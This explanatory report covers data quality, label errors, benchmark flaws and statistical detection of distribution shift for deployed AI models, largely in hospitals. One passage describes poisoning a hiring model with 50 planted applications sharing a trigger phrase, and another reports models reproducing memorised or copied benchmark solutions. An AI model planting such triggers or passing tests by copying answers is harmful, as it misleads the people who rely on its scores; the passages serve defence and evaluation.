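A record is accurate if it matches what happened to the patient. Labels must be accurate as well as measurements, because if staff recorded a deteriorating patient as stable, the model trains on a wrong label. Completeness is the share of needed values that are present. Doctors order a lactate test mainly when they suspect serious illness, so a hospital can lack lactate values for most patients and still have sound data. But if the share of patients with a value suddenly halves because someone redesigned the order form, the model has lost information it relied on.

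Data are representative if they include enough of each kind of patient the system will be used on. They are timely if they are recent enough for their purpose. Yesterday's lactate result is fine for a study of death rates but too old for a score that the software recalculates every 15 minutes. Consistency means the same thing has the same name, unit and definition throughout. Provenance is the history of the data, including where and when they originated and who has owned them.

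The need for enough cases can conflict with the need for recent ones. If a hospital needs ten years of records to find enough cases of deterioration in women who have recently given birth, many of those cases will predate changes in treatment and record-keeping. A training set from the last twelve months would be up to date but contain too few of these cases.

Part 2 of the ISO/IEC series lists 23 data quality characteristics, including relevance, balance and auditability, and provides measures for them. Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality, and Part 4 covers the preparation of training and evaluation data, including labelling. Part 2 became an ISO/IEC standard with European status in 2025 but is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

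### What Article 10 requires

The AI Act legally requires the data for high-risk systems to be fit for use. Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 10*, training data, validation data (cases that developers use to tune a model) and testing data must be relevant to the system's intended purpose, sufficiently representative for it and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The original 2021 proposal lacked that qualifier, and hardly any large data set could have met its standard. *Recital 67*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, applies the same standard to labels.

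Article 10 also requires providers to look for biases and gaps, document the origin of the data, and take account of the place and setting where people will use the system. Providers must state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. If developers write a system's rules by hand instead of training a model, these requirements apply only to the test data. Article 10 lists "updating" among the preparation steps that a provider must manage, but it does not make timeliness a separate criterion.

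The article covers the data used to develop and test a system. Article 26 gives deployers a narrower duty for live inputs. A hospital that controls the inputs must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative, but Article 26 does not mention errors or missing values, the kind of fault in the lactate example.

### Four bodies of data

A deployed system depends on four bodies of data, which different people hold and which fail in different ways.

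| Data | Typical faults | Who can usually inspect them | Useful checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training data | Wrong labels, too few cases from some groups | Provider | Review of labels, counts by group and date |
| Test data | Wrong labels, overlap with the training data | Provider, or anyone if the test is public | Second labelling by experts, search for duplicates |
| Live inputs | Changed units, missing or late values | Deployer, and the provider if it receives them | Automatic checks on each batch |
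| New data for retraining | Labels that the system influenced, tampering, AI-written text | Whoever retrains the model | Records of origin, comparison of versions on a fixed test |

The original training data are easy to forget after release because nobody changes them. Suppose pregnant women account for 1% of the hospital admissions in the training data, the same share as on the wards at the time. A nearby maternity hospital then closes, and their share on the wards rises to 8%. The training data no longer represent the hospital's patients, even though every record is as accurate as before.

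Changes in medical practice can also make labels outdated. If doctors start sending patients to intensive care earlier, some patients previously labelled "stable" would now count as having deteriorated. A fixed training set therefore needs periodic review against current use, and statistical tests for shifts in the data can help show when a review is due.

### Checking each batch as it arrives

Naveed and colleagues trace faults such as wrong formats and missing values to a lack of constraints on the inputs or to bugs in the software that collects and prepares the data. The usual defence goes back to *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019), by Breck, Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues at Google. Their system checks each batch of data against a schema, which lists the expected fields, each field's type and permitted values, and how often a value may be missing. Software can draft the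 schema from past data for an engineer to correct. When a batch breaks a rule, the engineer repairs the data or, if the change is legitimate, updates the schema.

A rule that only limits the range of each value can miss a change of units. Suppose the schema accepts any lactate value between 0.2 and 30. After the laboratory's change of units, a healthy patient's reading of 9 still passes, because a critically ill patient could have a lactate of 9 in the old unit, mmol/L. Only patients whose true level is above 3.3 mmol/L would break the rule. A rule that each day's median must lie between 0.8 and 2.5 would catch the fault on the first day. If each value arrives with its unit, a rule that the unit must be "mmol/L" would catch it on the first record.

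More rules also mean more false alarms. With three rules for each of 31 measures, a hospital that runs them hourly makes 2,232 checks a day. If 0.5% of these fail by chance, engineers get about 11 false alerts a day and may start to ignore them, as nurses do with bedside alarms. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) reports a method that improved precision, the share of alerts that point to real problems, by a factor of 2.1 on average in a case study at a large technology company. If precision had been 20%, that would raise it to 42%, so most alerts would still be false.

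### Finding wrong labels

A schema cannot detect a wrong label, because "stable" is a permitted value whether or not it is correct for the case. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) presents a method for finding labels that a model's predictions contradict. A model first estimates the probability of each class for every case, without having trained on that case. The threshold for each class is the model's average probability for that class among the cases labeled with it. Among the classes whose thresholds a case reaches, the method picks the most probable one, and if that differs from the recorded label, the label is a suspected error.

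The table applies the method to seven invented patients.

| Patient | Recorded label | Probability of "deteriorated" | Probability of "stable" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deteriorated | 0.90 | 0.10 | Label supported |
| 2 | Deteriorated | 0.80 | 0.20 | Label supported |
| 3 | Deteriorated | 0.10 | 0.90 | Probably stable |
| 4 | Stable | 0.05 | 0.95 | Label supported |
| 5 | Stable | 0.10 | 0.90 | Label supported |
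| 6 | Stable | 0.70 | 0.30 | Probably deteriorated |
| 7 | Stable | 0.55 | 0.45 | No conclusion |

The threshold for "deteriorated" is (0.90 + 0.80 + 0.10) ÷ 3 = 0.60, and the threshold for "stable" is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.30 + 0.45) ÷ 4 = 0.65. The labels for patients 3 and 6 therefore need checking. A simpler method that compares each label with the more probable class would also flag patient 7, whose probability of "deteriorated" is only 0.55. The thresholds also correct for a model that is consistently overconfident about one class, because that class gets a higher threshold.

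Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, not on the individual case. In a hospital this is often false. If staff on one understaffed ward regularly miss deteriorations at night, a model trained on their records can learn that patients there are usually stable. Its predictions then agree with the wrong labels, so the method flags nothing. Even on simple photographs, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the errors flagged by confident learning did not match well with those people recognised.

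### Wrong answers in standard tests

Test sets contain wrong labels too, and these distort the scores people use to choose between models. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten well-known datasets of images, text and sound. Five online workers reviewed each flagged item, except in the two largest datasets, where they reviewed only a sample. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

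On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate was 0.15% in MNIST (handwritten digits), 5.83% in ImageNet (photographs), and 10.12% in QuickDraw (quick sketches). These are minimum figures because nobody reviewed the items that the method had not flagged.

On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong, but the share ranged from 15% in MNIST to 90% in the sound collection AudioSet. Automatically deleting flagged labels would therefore remove many correct ones, particularly on unusual cases. One false alarm was a photograph of a runway taken from inside an aeroplane. Human reviewers could not always supply the right label either, and a majority agreed on the suggested replacement for only 1,428 of ImageNet's 2,916 confirmed errors.

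Correcting the label errors did not change the ranking of models on ImageNet or on CIFAR-10, another image collection. However, larger models reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones. If the share of mislabelled images in ImageNet were 6% higher, ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. Those models are now old, but a hospital that compares two products on badly labelled records could still buy the worse one.

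### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

A carefully checked benchmark can also lose its value. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python software. A model receives a description of the problem and the code, and passes if its solution satisfies tests it has not seen. OpenAI released the set in August 2024, after engineers had reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three engineers on each. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it, for two reasons it explains in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

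Flaws in the benchmark caused many of the remaining failures. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Most often, the tests required a detail missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name. The flawed problems made up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every other problem would score about 84%. The best score at the time was already 80.9%.

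Models had also seen some of the answers during training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about each problem. For some problems, all three reproduced the original solution or exact details of the description. Gemini could do this from the problem's ID alone. The 500 problems had not changed since 2024, but their solutions were public, so they had ended up in training data. A developer that kept using the test could have reported steady progress that came partly from exposure to the answers.

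OpenAI competes on such tests, so it has an interest in how people regard them, but it built this one itself and published examples of the faults. Epoch AI, an independent research group, also marks the test as flawed in *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and leading models' pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 faulty tasks, while software engineers found 249. Some tests let incomplete solutions pass, so the flaws could raise scores as well as lower them. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped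 the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

### Records of origin and retraining data

A developer can keep test problems out of its training data only if it knows what the data contain and where they came from. For hospital data, a useful provenance record names the source system, the extraction date, any filters and every later change. It should also include a hash, a short code that software computes from a file and that changes if even one character is altered. An auditor can recompute the hash to confirm that a file is the one the provider originally documented, though a match doesn't show that the contents were correct. Provenance records also make repairs easier. If the laboratory changed its lactate units on 3 March, an engineer can find every later value in the training data and convert it.

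Data for retraining need extra care because the system may have influenced them. Article 10 mentions biases that arise when a system's outputs affect its future inputs. Suppose 100 patients are about to deteriorate, the model flags 70, and prompt treatment prevents deterioration in 40. The records then show 60 deteriorations, plus 40 stable patients who had looked very ill. A model retrained on these records would learn to give similar patients lower scores, and staff might no longer treat them in time. Confident learning might flag the 40 labels as errors, but they correctly describe what happened. The hospital should record alerts and treatment along with each outcome, so that engineers can account for them when retraining.

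AI-written text can also lower data quality. If a tool such as Hyperscribe adds a symptom that the patient never mentioned, and the doctor misses it, the error enters the medical record and possibly the training data of the next model. Rare wordings and unusual cases can also disappear after several rounds of training on model output. Software that tries to detect AI-written text misses some of it and wrongly flags some human writing. It is safer to mark AI-drafted text when the tool produces it, and then exclude it from retraining or limit its share.

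Tampering is harder to find because the attacker tries to make false records look normal. Suppose a company retrains its hiring model on 100,000 applications, and someone adds 50 invented ones that all contain the same unusual phrase and are labelled "good hire". Average accuracy would barely change, but the model might learn to favour anyone who uses the phrase. The company can restrict who may add data, search for groups of similar records, and compare models trained with and without each new source. It should also test every version on a fixed set of expert-checked cases that are never used for training, although this test would miss the attack if none of the cases contained the phrase.

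### Accurate records of the wrong thing

Data could pass all the checks so far and still be unfit for their use. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering extra care. The programmes were for people with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted what each patient's health care would cost. Such tools assess roughly 200 million people a year, according to industry estimates.

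The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for extra help. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those who received extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

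This happened because unequal access to care reduced spending on Black patients compared with equally ill White patients. Across the sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic conditions than White patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540 a year).

Even if the cost records had been accurate, complete, timely and consistent, with a full history and a representative set of patients, they would have been poor data for finding the patients with the greatest medical need, because they measured cost. They would have suited an insurer planning its budget. In the terms of ISO/IEC and Article 10, the data lacked relevance for finding those patients. The Article 10 duty to state what the data are supposed to measure is aimed at this kind of mistake, but it helps only if someone then tests whether the data measure it.

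Repeated monitoring might not have found the problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) notes that models predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, so a hospital that compared predicted with actual costs every month would have seen no racial gap in accuracy. The study also proposes a method for comparing possible labels before developers commit to one. The study compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as labels on a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, and reports that this sample was enough to identify the least biased label.

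### What an outsider can check without the training data

Obermeyer and colleagues could explain the disparity because they knew what the algorithm predicted and had its inputs and the patients' later outcomes. They note that outsiders without such access can document a disparity but only guess at its cause. An auditor without the training data can still detect the disparity by using the scores and the patients' race and health records to compare how ill Black and White patients are at the same score.

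An auditor working with a hospital can also inspect the live inputs, which the hospital holds, and run the model on new cases that experts have labelled independently. Correct labels often arrive late or never in live use, so these cases may be the only quick way to measure accuracy. With a generative model, the auditor can look for memorised test answers, as OpenAI did with its competitors' models. A model that reproduces an answer word for word was very probably trained on it, but a model may also have been trained on answers it does not reproduce.

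The auditor needs the provider's help to answer some questions. The provider can supply hashes, labelling instructions and counts of cases by group, year and hospital without handing over patient records. It can also run the auditor's software on its own computers and return only the totals. The auditor can use a hash from the first assessment to check that the provider used the right file.

If the provider refuses access to the training data, an outsider cannot measure the rate of wrong labels or rule out planted examples. A notified body could demand the data sets, but the internal control procedure does not involve one.

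## Detecting that the data have changed

Live data can pass every quality check and still differ from the data used to build the model. Detecting this takes statistics, because two groups of patients are never exactly alike, even when nothing about the hospital has changed. Someone has to decide how large a difference counts as real, and then whether a real difference does harm.

### Three kinds of shift

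Let x stand for a patient's inputs, such as age and pulse, and y for the answer, which here is whether the patient deteriorates. P(x,y) is the probability of each combination of inputs and answer, and it is the product of two parts:

P(x,y) = P(x) P(y|x)

P(x) describes which patients come to the hospital, and P(y|x) is the probability of deterioration for a patient with given inputs. Statisticians can also split P(x,y) into P(y), which is how common each answer is, and P(x|y), which is how the inputs are distributed among patients with that answer.

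| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs | The relation between inputs and answer | A retirement home opens nearby and more patients are over 80 |
| Label shift | How common each answer is | What patients with each answer look like | Influenza makes deterioration more common in winter |
| Concept drift | The relation between inputs and answer | The inputs | A new treatment means that patients with the same readings deteriorate less often |

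Label shift is the easiest kind of shift to correct because, as Dolin and colleagues explain, a hospital can adjust the estimated risks without retraining the model. If the share of patients who deteriorate falls from 20% to 10%, the overall odds of deterioration fall from 0.25 to 0.11. The hospital should then multiply each patient's odds by the ratio of the two, 0.44, so an estimated risk of 50% becomes 31%.

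Real changes often combine several kinds of shift. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) point out in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that during an epidemic, a disease can become more common while mutations and vaccines change its symptoms. Dolin and colleagues list a change of laboratory units under covariate shift, but it also changes the relation between inputs and outcome, because the same lactate reading then means something different.

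### The Population Stability Index

Banks have long had to watch for shifts without knowing the right answers. A bank may wait twelve months to learn whether a customer repays a loan, so in the meantime it checks whether new applicants resemble those it used to build its scoring model. The most widely used measure for this check, according to du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, is the Population Stability Index (PSI). An engineer divides an input into bins and compares each bin's expected share e, from the original data, with its actual share a:

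PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e)

The two factors always have the same sign, so growth in one bin cannot cancel out decline in another. Here is the calculation for patients' ages:

| Age | e | a | a − e | ln(a/e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.15 | −0.357 | 0.0535 |
| 60 to 79 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.154 | 0.0077 |
| 80 or over | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.0405 |

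The index is about 0.10. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial change. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data quality measures for medical AI, calls a change significant above 0.2. These thresholds are conventions and are not based on how much a shift harms a model. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest the overlap, which is easier to explain. It is the sum, over all bins, of the smaller of the two shares. In the age example, it is 35 + 30 + 20 = 85%.

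The index also depends on how many records there are. With B bins, n new records and m original ones, chance alone produces an average index of about (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m). *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) relates the index to a standard statistical distribution, from which this average follows. With ten bins, 50 new patients and a very large original data set, the average is 0.18, close to the alarm limit even though nothing has changed. The index becomes infinite if a bin that used to contain patients is empty one day.

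In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring by drawing each day's records at random from one unchanging data set. With a limit of 0.2, the index raised a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 12 days with 150, on fewer than two with 200, and on none with 300 or more. The exact numbers come from a single data set with 14 inputs, but the remedy of pooling records over a longer period applies widely. For example, a hospital that admits 50 patients a day would do better to calculate the index weekly, on 350 patients.

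### A forecast that fails its drift check

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), a technical specification from a European standards body, includes an invented example in which a system's conformity depends on this index. ACME Retail Analytics supplies an online shop with a model that forecasts the coming week's sales of thousands of products. If customers change their habits and nobody notices, the shop will order too much of some products and run out of others.

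ACME's quality team turns the AI Act's articles on risk management and on accuracy and robustness into a rule that the population stability index (PSI) between training data and live data must not exceed 0.20. Software checks this every day and whenever ACME releases a new version, and it keeps the evidence for a year.

On 7 August 2025 the index stands at 0.27, after three consecutive days above the limit. The automatic report records a failure and changes the system's status to "non-conformant (temporary)". It also gives a repair plan, under which ACME will retrain the model on recent data and update the input scaling by 15 August. The result is therefore an audit finding with a criterion, a status and a deadline, whereas an ordinary monitoring alert might only be an email to an engineer.

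The rule behind the finding is less convincing. ETSI does not explain how ACME combines many inputs into one index. The written rule gives only the limit, so it is unclear whether a single day above 0.20 would have led to the finding. The repair plan also calls for retraining, although the example does not show that the forecasts had become less accurate or explain why the data had changed. If a broken data feed caused the shift, ACME would be retraining its model on faulty data.

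### Tests that compare whole distributions

An index based on bins cannot detect changes within a bin. If patients aged 60 to 79 used to be mostly 62 and are now mostly 78, the index stays at zero. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no bins. For every age, it compares the share of patients at or below that age in the old and new data, and takes the largest gap. The test detects a change at the 5% level if this gap exceeds 1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm)), where n and m are the numbers of patients in the old and new data. At this level, chance alone would trigger the test at most one time in twenty.

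In the age example, the share of patients under 60 fell from 50% to 35%, so the largest gap is at least 0.15. With 200 patients in each group, the limit is 0.136, so the test detects a change. With 100 in each group, the limit is 0.192, and a gap of 0.15 would be too small to detect.

The test flags trivial changes when the samples are very large. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank with 100,000 customers in each sample, where the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. The test rejects the hypothesis that nothing has changed, with a p-value of 0.15%, though few banks would care about the difference. The PSI for the same change is only 0.0001.

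The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test examines one input at a time, so it can miss a change in how inputs combine. For example, ages and pulses might each have the same distribution as before, while fast pulses now occur mostly in young patients. Maximum mean discrepancy can detect this by comparing how similar patients are within the old records, within the new records, and between the two. Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old records from new ones. If it does clearly better than chance on records it was not trained on, the data have changed.

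A permutation test can turn almost any such measure into a formal test. Software pools the two groups, reassigns the labels "old" and "new" at random, and measures the difference again. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If 12 of these random divisions produce a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 1.2%.

A simpler test is sometimes more sensitive than an elaborate one. When Singh shifted one of the 14 inputs, age, by up to 20 years, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the affected days, while maximum mean discrepancy with its default settings almost never did.

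### Harmless shifts and invisible harm

All these tests use only the inputs, so they work before anyone knows the right answers. For the same reason, they can be wrong in two ways about whether the model still works.

Suppose a university opens near the hospital and the shares of the three age groups move from 50, 30 and 20% to 80, 15 and 5%. The PSI is 0.45, far above the usual limits. Yet *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar case as its example of a harmless shift. The shift is harmless there because the hypothetical sepsis model was trained on many young adults, whose risk is both lower and easier to predict. Now suppose instead that the age shares do not change, but a new strain of bacteria makes sepsis much more common among the young. The PSI is then zero, even though the model underestimates the risk for the young patients, who make up half the total.

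How large a change looks is a poor guide to how much it will reduce a model's accuracy, even for images. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on handwritten digits and then distorted the digits in several ways. Only moving the digit within the picture consistently and seriously reduced the network's accuracy, although this is arguably the least harmful of the changes to a human eye.

Monitoring the model's errors avoids the second mistake but can lead to wrong conclusions about the cause. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) compared detectors on artificial streams of 20,000 records in which the inputs or the relation changed halfway. A detector that monitored only inputs detected the input shift within 1,000 records but missed every change in the relation. Detectors based on errors also raised alarms when only the inputs had changed, and an engineer would normally take such an alarm as a reason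 to retrain. Retraining raised accuracy from 60% to 86% on one stream where the relation had changed. After a pure input shift, retraining used 2,000 labelled cases and raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

Oda proposes measuring the change in inputs and the change in the relation separately. A third verdict, "incomparable", covers cases where the old and new data overlap too little to tell whether the relation has changed. The method made no false alarms and missed no changes in 40 runs, but it needed 500 to 1,650 records to detect a change. Oda's reimplementation of WATCH found some sharp changes within about 50 records, but missed three of five subtler ones after it was calibrated to avoid false alarms. Oda invented the first method and also designed the test that produced both results.

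Knowing the kind of shift does not reveal its cause. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, describes a shop whose records suddenly show fewer page visits by young customers. The shop may be running an advertising campaign for older people, in which case the engineer can wait. A competitor's sale may have changed young customers' behaviour, which calls for retraining. Or someone may have changed a data format without notice, in which case the engineer should repair the data feed. To identify the cause, the engineer needs error logs, campaign dates and market news as well as the drift alert.

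### What happens when someone tests every day

A test at the 5% level is designed for a single use. If a hospital runs an independent test each day for 30 days and the data don't change, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

Adding each day's cases to a running total and retesting the total causes the same problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated unchanging data and tested it with a method designed to raise a false alarm at most 10% of the time. The method stayed within that limit when they tested once, but when they tested after every new record, the share of runs with a false alarm soon exceeded 10%. *Who Drifted* (2026) reports a larger effect in systems where one language model grades another's answers. A standard test on a moving window raised false alarms in 75% of unchanging streams in one data set and 67% in another.

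The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error among the tests. With 30 daily tests and a total allowed error of 5%, each test runs at the 0.17% level. Real changes then have to be larger before a test detects them. Singh recommends the correction where stability matters most, but the paper's detailed tables list the same number of false alarms with and without it, so they provide no evidence that it helped.

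If the monitoring had no end date, the hospital would have to give each later test a smaller share of the 5%. One schedule that Podkopaev and Ramdas examine leaves about 0.003% for the thirtieth test. They show that such corrections are more cautious than necessary, because successive tests on a running total use mostly the same data.

Factories have long used control charts for repeated checks. One type, the CUSUM chart, adds up small deviations, so it can detect a slow or slight change that no single day would reveal. Suppose 40% of patients normally have no lactate value, and the share rises to 43%. If the chart subtracts one percentage point from each day's deviation, its total grows by two points a day and passes a limit of ten on the sixth day. A rule that raises an alarm only above 46% would never detect this rise. However, a CUSUM chart will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough,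 and its limit determines how often that happens.

### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

Sequential tests can limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Prinster and colleagues explain these tests by describing a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the odds are fair and she cannot expect to gain. The probability that her money ever reaches c units is then at most 1/c, no matter how long she plays. A hospital that raises an alarm when the money reaches 20 units has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, even if it checks the total after every patient.

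In the age example, 20% of patients used to be 80 or over, and the gambler can bet that the share has risen to 30%. Each new patient in this age group multiplies her money by 0.30/0.20 = 1.5, and every other patient multiplies it by 0.70/0.80 = 0.875. If nothing has changed, the average factor is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1, so the game is fair. If the share really is 30%, her money typically grows by almost 3% per patient and reaches 20 after about 106 patients. If the share has risen only to 25%, she needs about 406 patients, even if she bets on 25%.

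A late change takes longer to detect. After 500 patients without a change, the gambler's money has typically shrunk to a few millionths of a unit. If the share then rises to 30%, she needs about 560 more patients to reach 20 units. Practical versions therefore keep starting new tests, but each new test can raise a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a result that if each test has a false alarm probability of δ, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 1/δ records. To make the average wait at least 10,000 patients, the hospital would raise the limit from 20 to 10,000. A test that starts when the share rises to 30% would then need about 327 patients instead of 106.

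In Oda's experiments, a sequential test took about 20% longer to find changes than repeated ordinary tests, which don't control their false alarm rate. When the data also included borderline cases, the sequential test took 1.8 to 2.6 times as long to find the clear ones. The ordinary tests gave a confident verdict in 63% of runs on the borderline cases, but those verdicts were split almost evenly between two opposite actions. The delay seems worth accepting in such cases, at least where waiting does not endanger patients. In *Who Drifted*, a sequential test raised false alarms in about 3% of unchanging streams and still found 83% to 100% of the changes.

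Harmful changes tend to be easier to find when the test measures harm directly. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay in detecting a change is shorter when the model loses more accuracy. Podkopaev and Ramdas track the model's error rate and raise an alarm only when the live rate clearly exceeds the original one by more than a chosen tolerance. In one simulation, they allow 2.5 percentage points for uncertainty about the original rate and 5 points of tolerance, so a model with a measured original error rate of 10% would trigger an alarm only once the data showed a live rate above 17.5%.

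This test ignores harmless shifts, but it needs the correct answers. When Oda delayed the answers by 1,000 records, changes in the relation were detected exactly 1,000 records later, while detection of input shifts was unaffected. Sequential tests are still rare in auditing. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that researchers had not yet applied them to evidence for AI governance, and ETSI's drift example uses a fixed daily limit with no stated false alarm rate.

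### Separate tests for data and performance

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should use separate formal tests for a change in the data and a loss of performance. The null hypothesis of the data test is that the old and new distributions are equal. The null hypothesis of the performance test is that performance has fallen by no more than a tolerance τ, which the hospital sets according to what matters clinically. If the data test finds a significant change, the hospital runs the performance test. If performance has fallen too far, the hospital looks for the patients most affected, collects correct answers for them and recalibrates the model.

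Under this scheme, the new university would set off the data test but not the performance test, so nobody would retrain a model that still works. But the result depends heavily on the choice of measure. The deterioration model that Kopanitsa followed would pass on AUROC with a tolerance of 0.05 but fail on calibration slope with almost any tolerance.

Average accuracy can also stay the same while accuracy for one group declines. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% for women and rises from 80% to 90% for men, the average at a hospital with equal numbers of each stays at 80%. Dolin and colleagues therefore also test whether correct and incorrect predictions are distributed among patients as they were before.

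The paper favors formal tests mainly because their error rates are explicit and another person can repeat the analysis. It contrasts them with models that keep learning from live data, which adapt quickly but need frequent correct answers and leave an auditor no fixed version to examine. The paper takes a position on predictive models and includes no experiment showing that its scheme protects patients better.

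Whether to test the data before testing performance is open to question. The relation between inputs and correct answers can change without any change in the inputs, so the data stage must include a test that uses correct answers. But a hospital that has those answers could test performance straight away. Testing the data is most useful before the answers are available, and afterwards it can help find the cause of a change in performance.

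The formal guarantees also assume that the records within each period are independent. The Epic index produces 96 scores a day for each patient, so a test that counts them as 96 separate patients would greatly overstate the evidence. The hospital could instead use one score per stay.

### Auditing by checking constraints

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) proposes defining auditing as monitoring for constraint violations under uncertainty. A constraint might be a limit on unfairness or on unsafe answers. The auditor repeatedly estimates the risk that the system violates the constraint, and someone intervenes when that risk becomes too high. Under this definition, a shift in the data matters only if it makes a violation more likely.

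The earlier fairness requirement allows a gap of up to five percentage points between women and men, and requires at least 200 deteriorations in each group. If the model flags 70% of the women and 66% of the men, the measured gap of four points meets the requirement. But with 200 cases per group, the gap's 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +13 points, so the true gap could easily exceed the limit. Narrowing the uncertainty to two points either way would take more than 4,000 deteriorations in each group, so a single hospital could not determine in a quarter whether the true gap is within the limit.

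Auditors can't use better statistics to decide which constraint to check. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The developer replied that its scores were equally reliable for both groups. Both could be right about the same data, because they used different definitions of fairness. Many researchers have no definition of safety and rely on recognising unsafe behaviour when they see it. The proposal is therefore most practical where a law or contract already sets a measurable limit.

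The auditor must also decide what to conclude when the evidence is unclear. The performance test of Dolin and colleagues assumes that the model is still good enough until the data show otherwise, so a hospital with few cases will rarely find a problem. In a conformity assessment, the vendor must prove that the model is good enough. An auditor can require the same proof after release by reversing the test's assumption, so that the model passes only if the whole confidence interval lies within the limit. The hospital with the four-point gap would then fail, or at least need more evidence before it could claim to treat women and men alike.

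## Measuring accuracy when the right answers come late or never

To prove that a model is still accurate, an auditor needs the correct answers for recent cases. These answers often arrive long after the model's output, and some never arrive.

### Late, missing and disputed answers

The wait for right answers depends on the use. For the Epic deterioration index, most outcomes are known within hours to days, according to Kopanitsa. A sepsis label takes days to weeks because it requires a review of the patient's chart or the hospital's diagnosis codes. A bank often learns that a card charge was fraudulent only when the customer reports it. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* reports that payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before they evaluate a fraud model, and calls this wait the "blind period". Loan outcomes take longer still, and recent loans nearly always look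 safe because few borrowers have had time to default.

Some answers never arrive because the model's own decision prevents anyone from seeing them. Suppose a bank's model approves 7,000 of 10,000 applicants and 95% of them repay. The model looks 95% accurate. But if 70% of the 3,000 rejected applicants would also have repaid, the model wrongly rejected 2,100 people, and its accuracy across all applicants is only 75.5%. The bank can estimate the repayment rate among rejected applicants by approving a few of them at random. With 150 such loans, the estimate would be accurate to within about seven percentage points, and about 45 of the loans would default. Hospitals have a related problem when treatment prevents the deterioration that a model predicted.

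Open-ended answers raise a different difficulty, because two doctors can write different but good summaries of the same consultation and still disagree about whether a third is acceptable. Rao and colleagues list the lack of high-quality correct answers as one of the barriers to monitoring, and point out that without such answers evaluators often can't reliably decide whether a language model's output is right.

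### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

Naveed and colleagues found that engineers often monitor the model's confidence when labels are missing. A classifier usually estimates the probability that each answer is correct. If these probabilities are right, their average is the expected accuracy. For five patients with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.65, the average is 0.80, so about four of the five answers should be correct.

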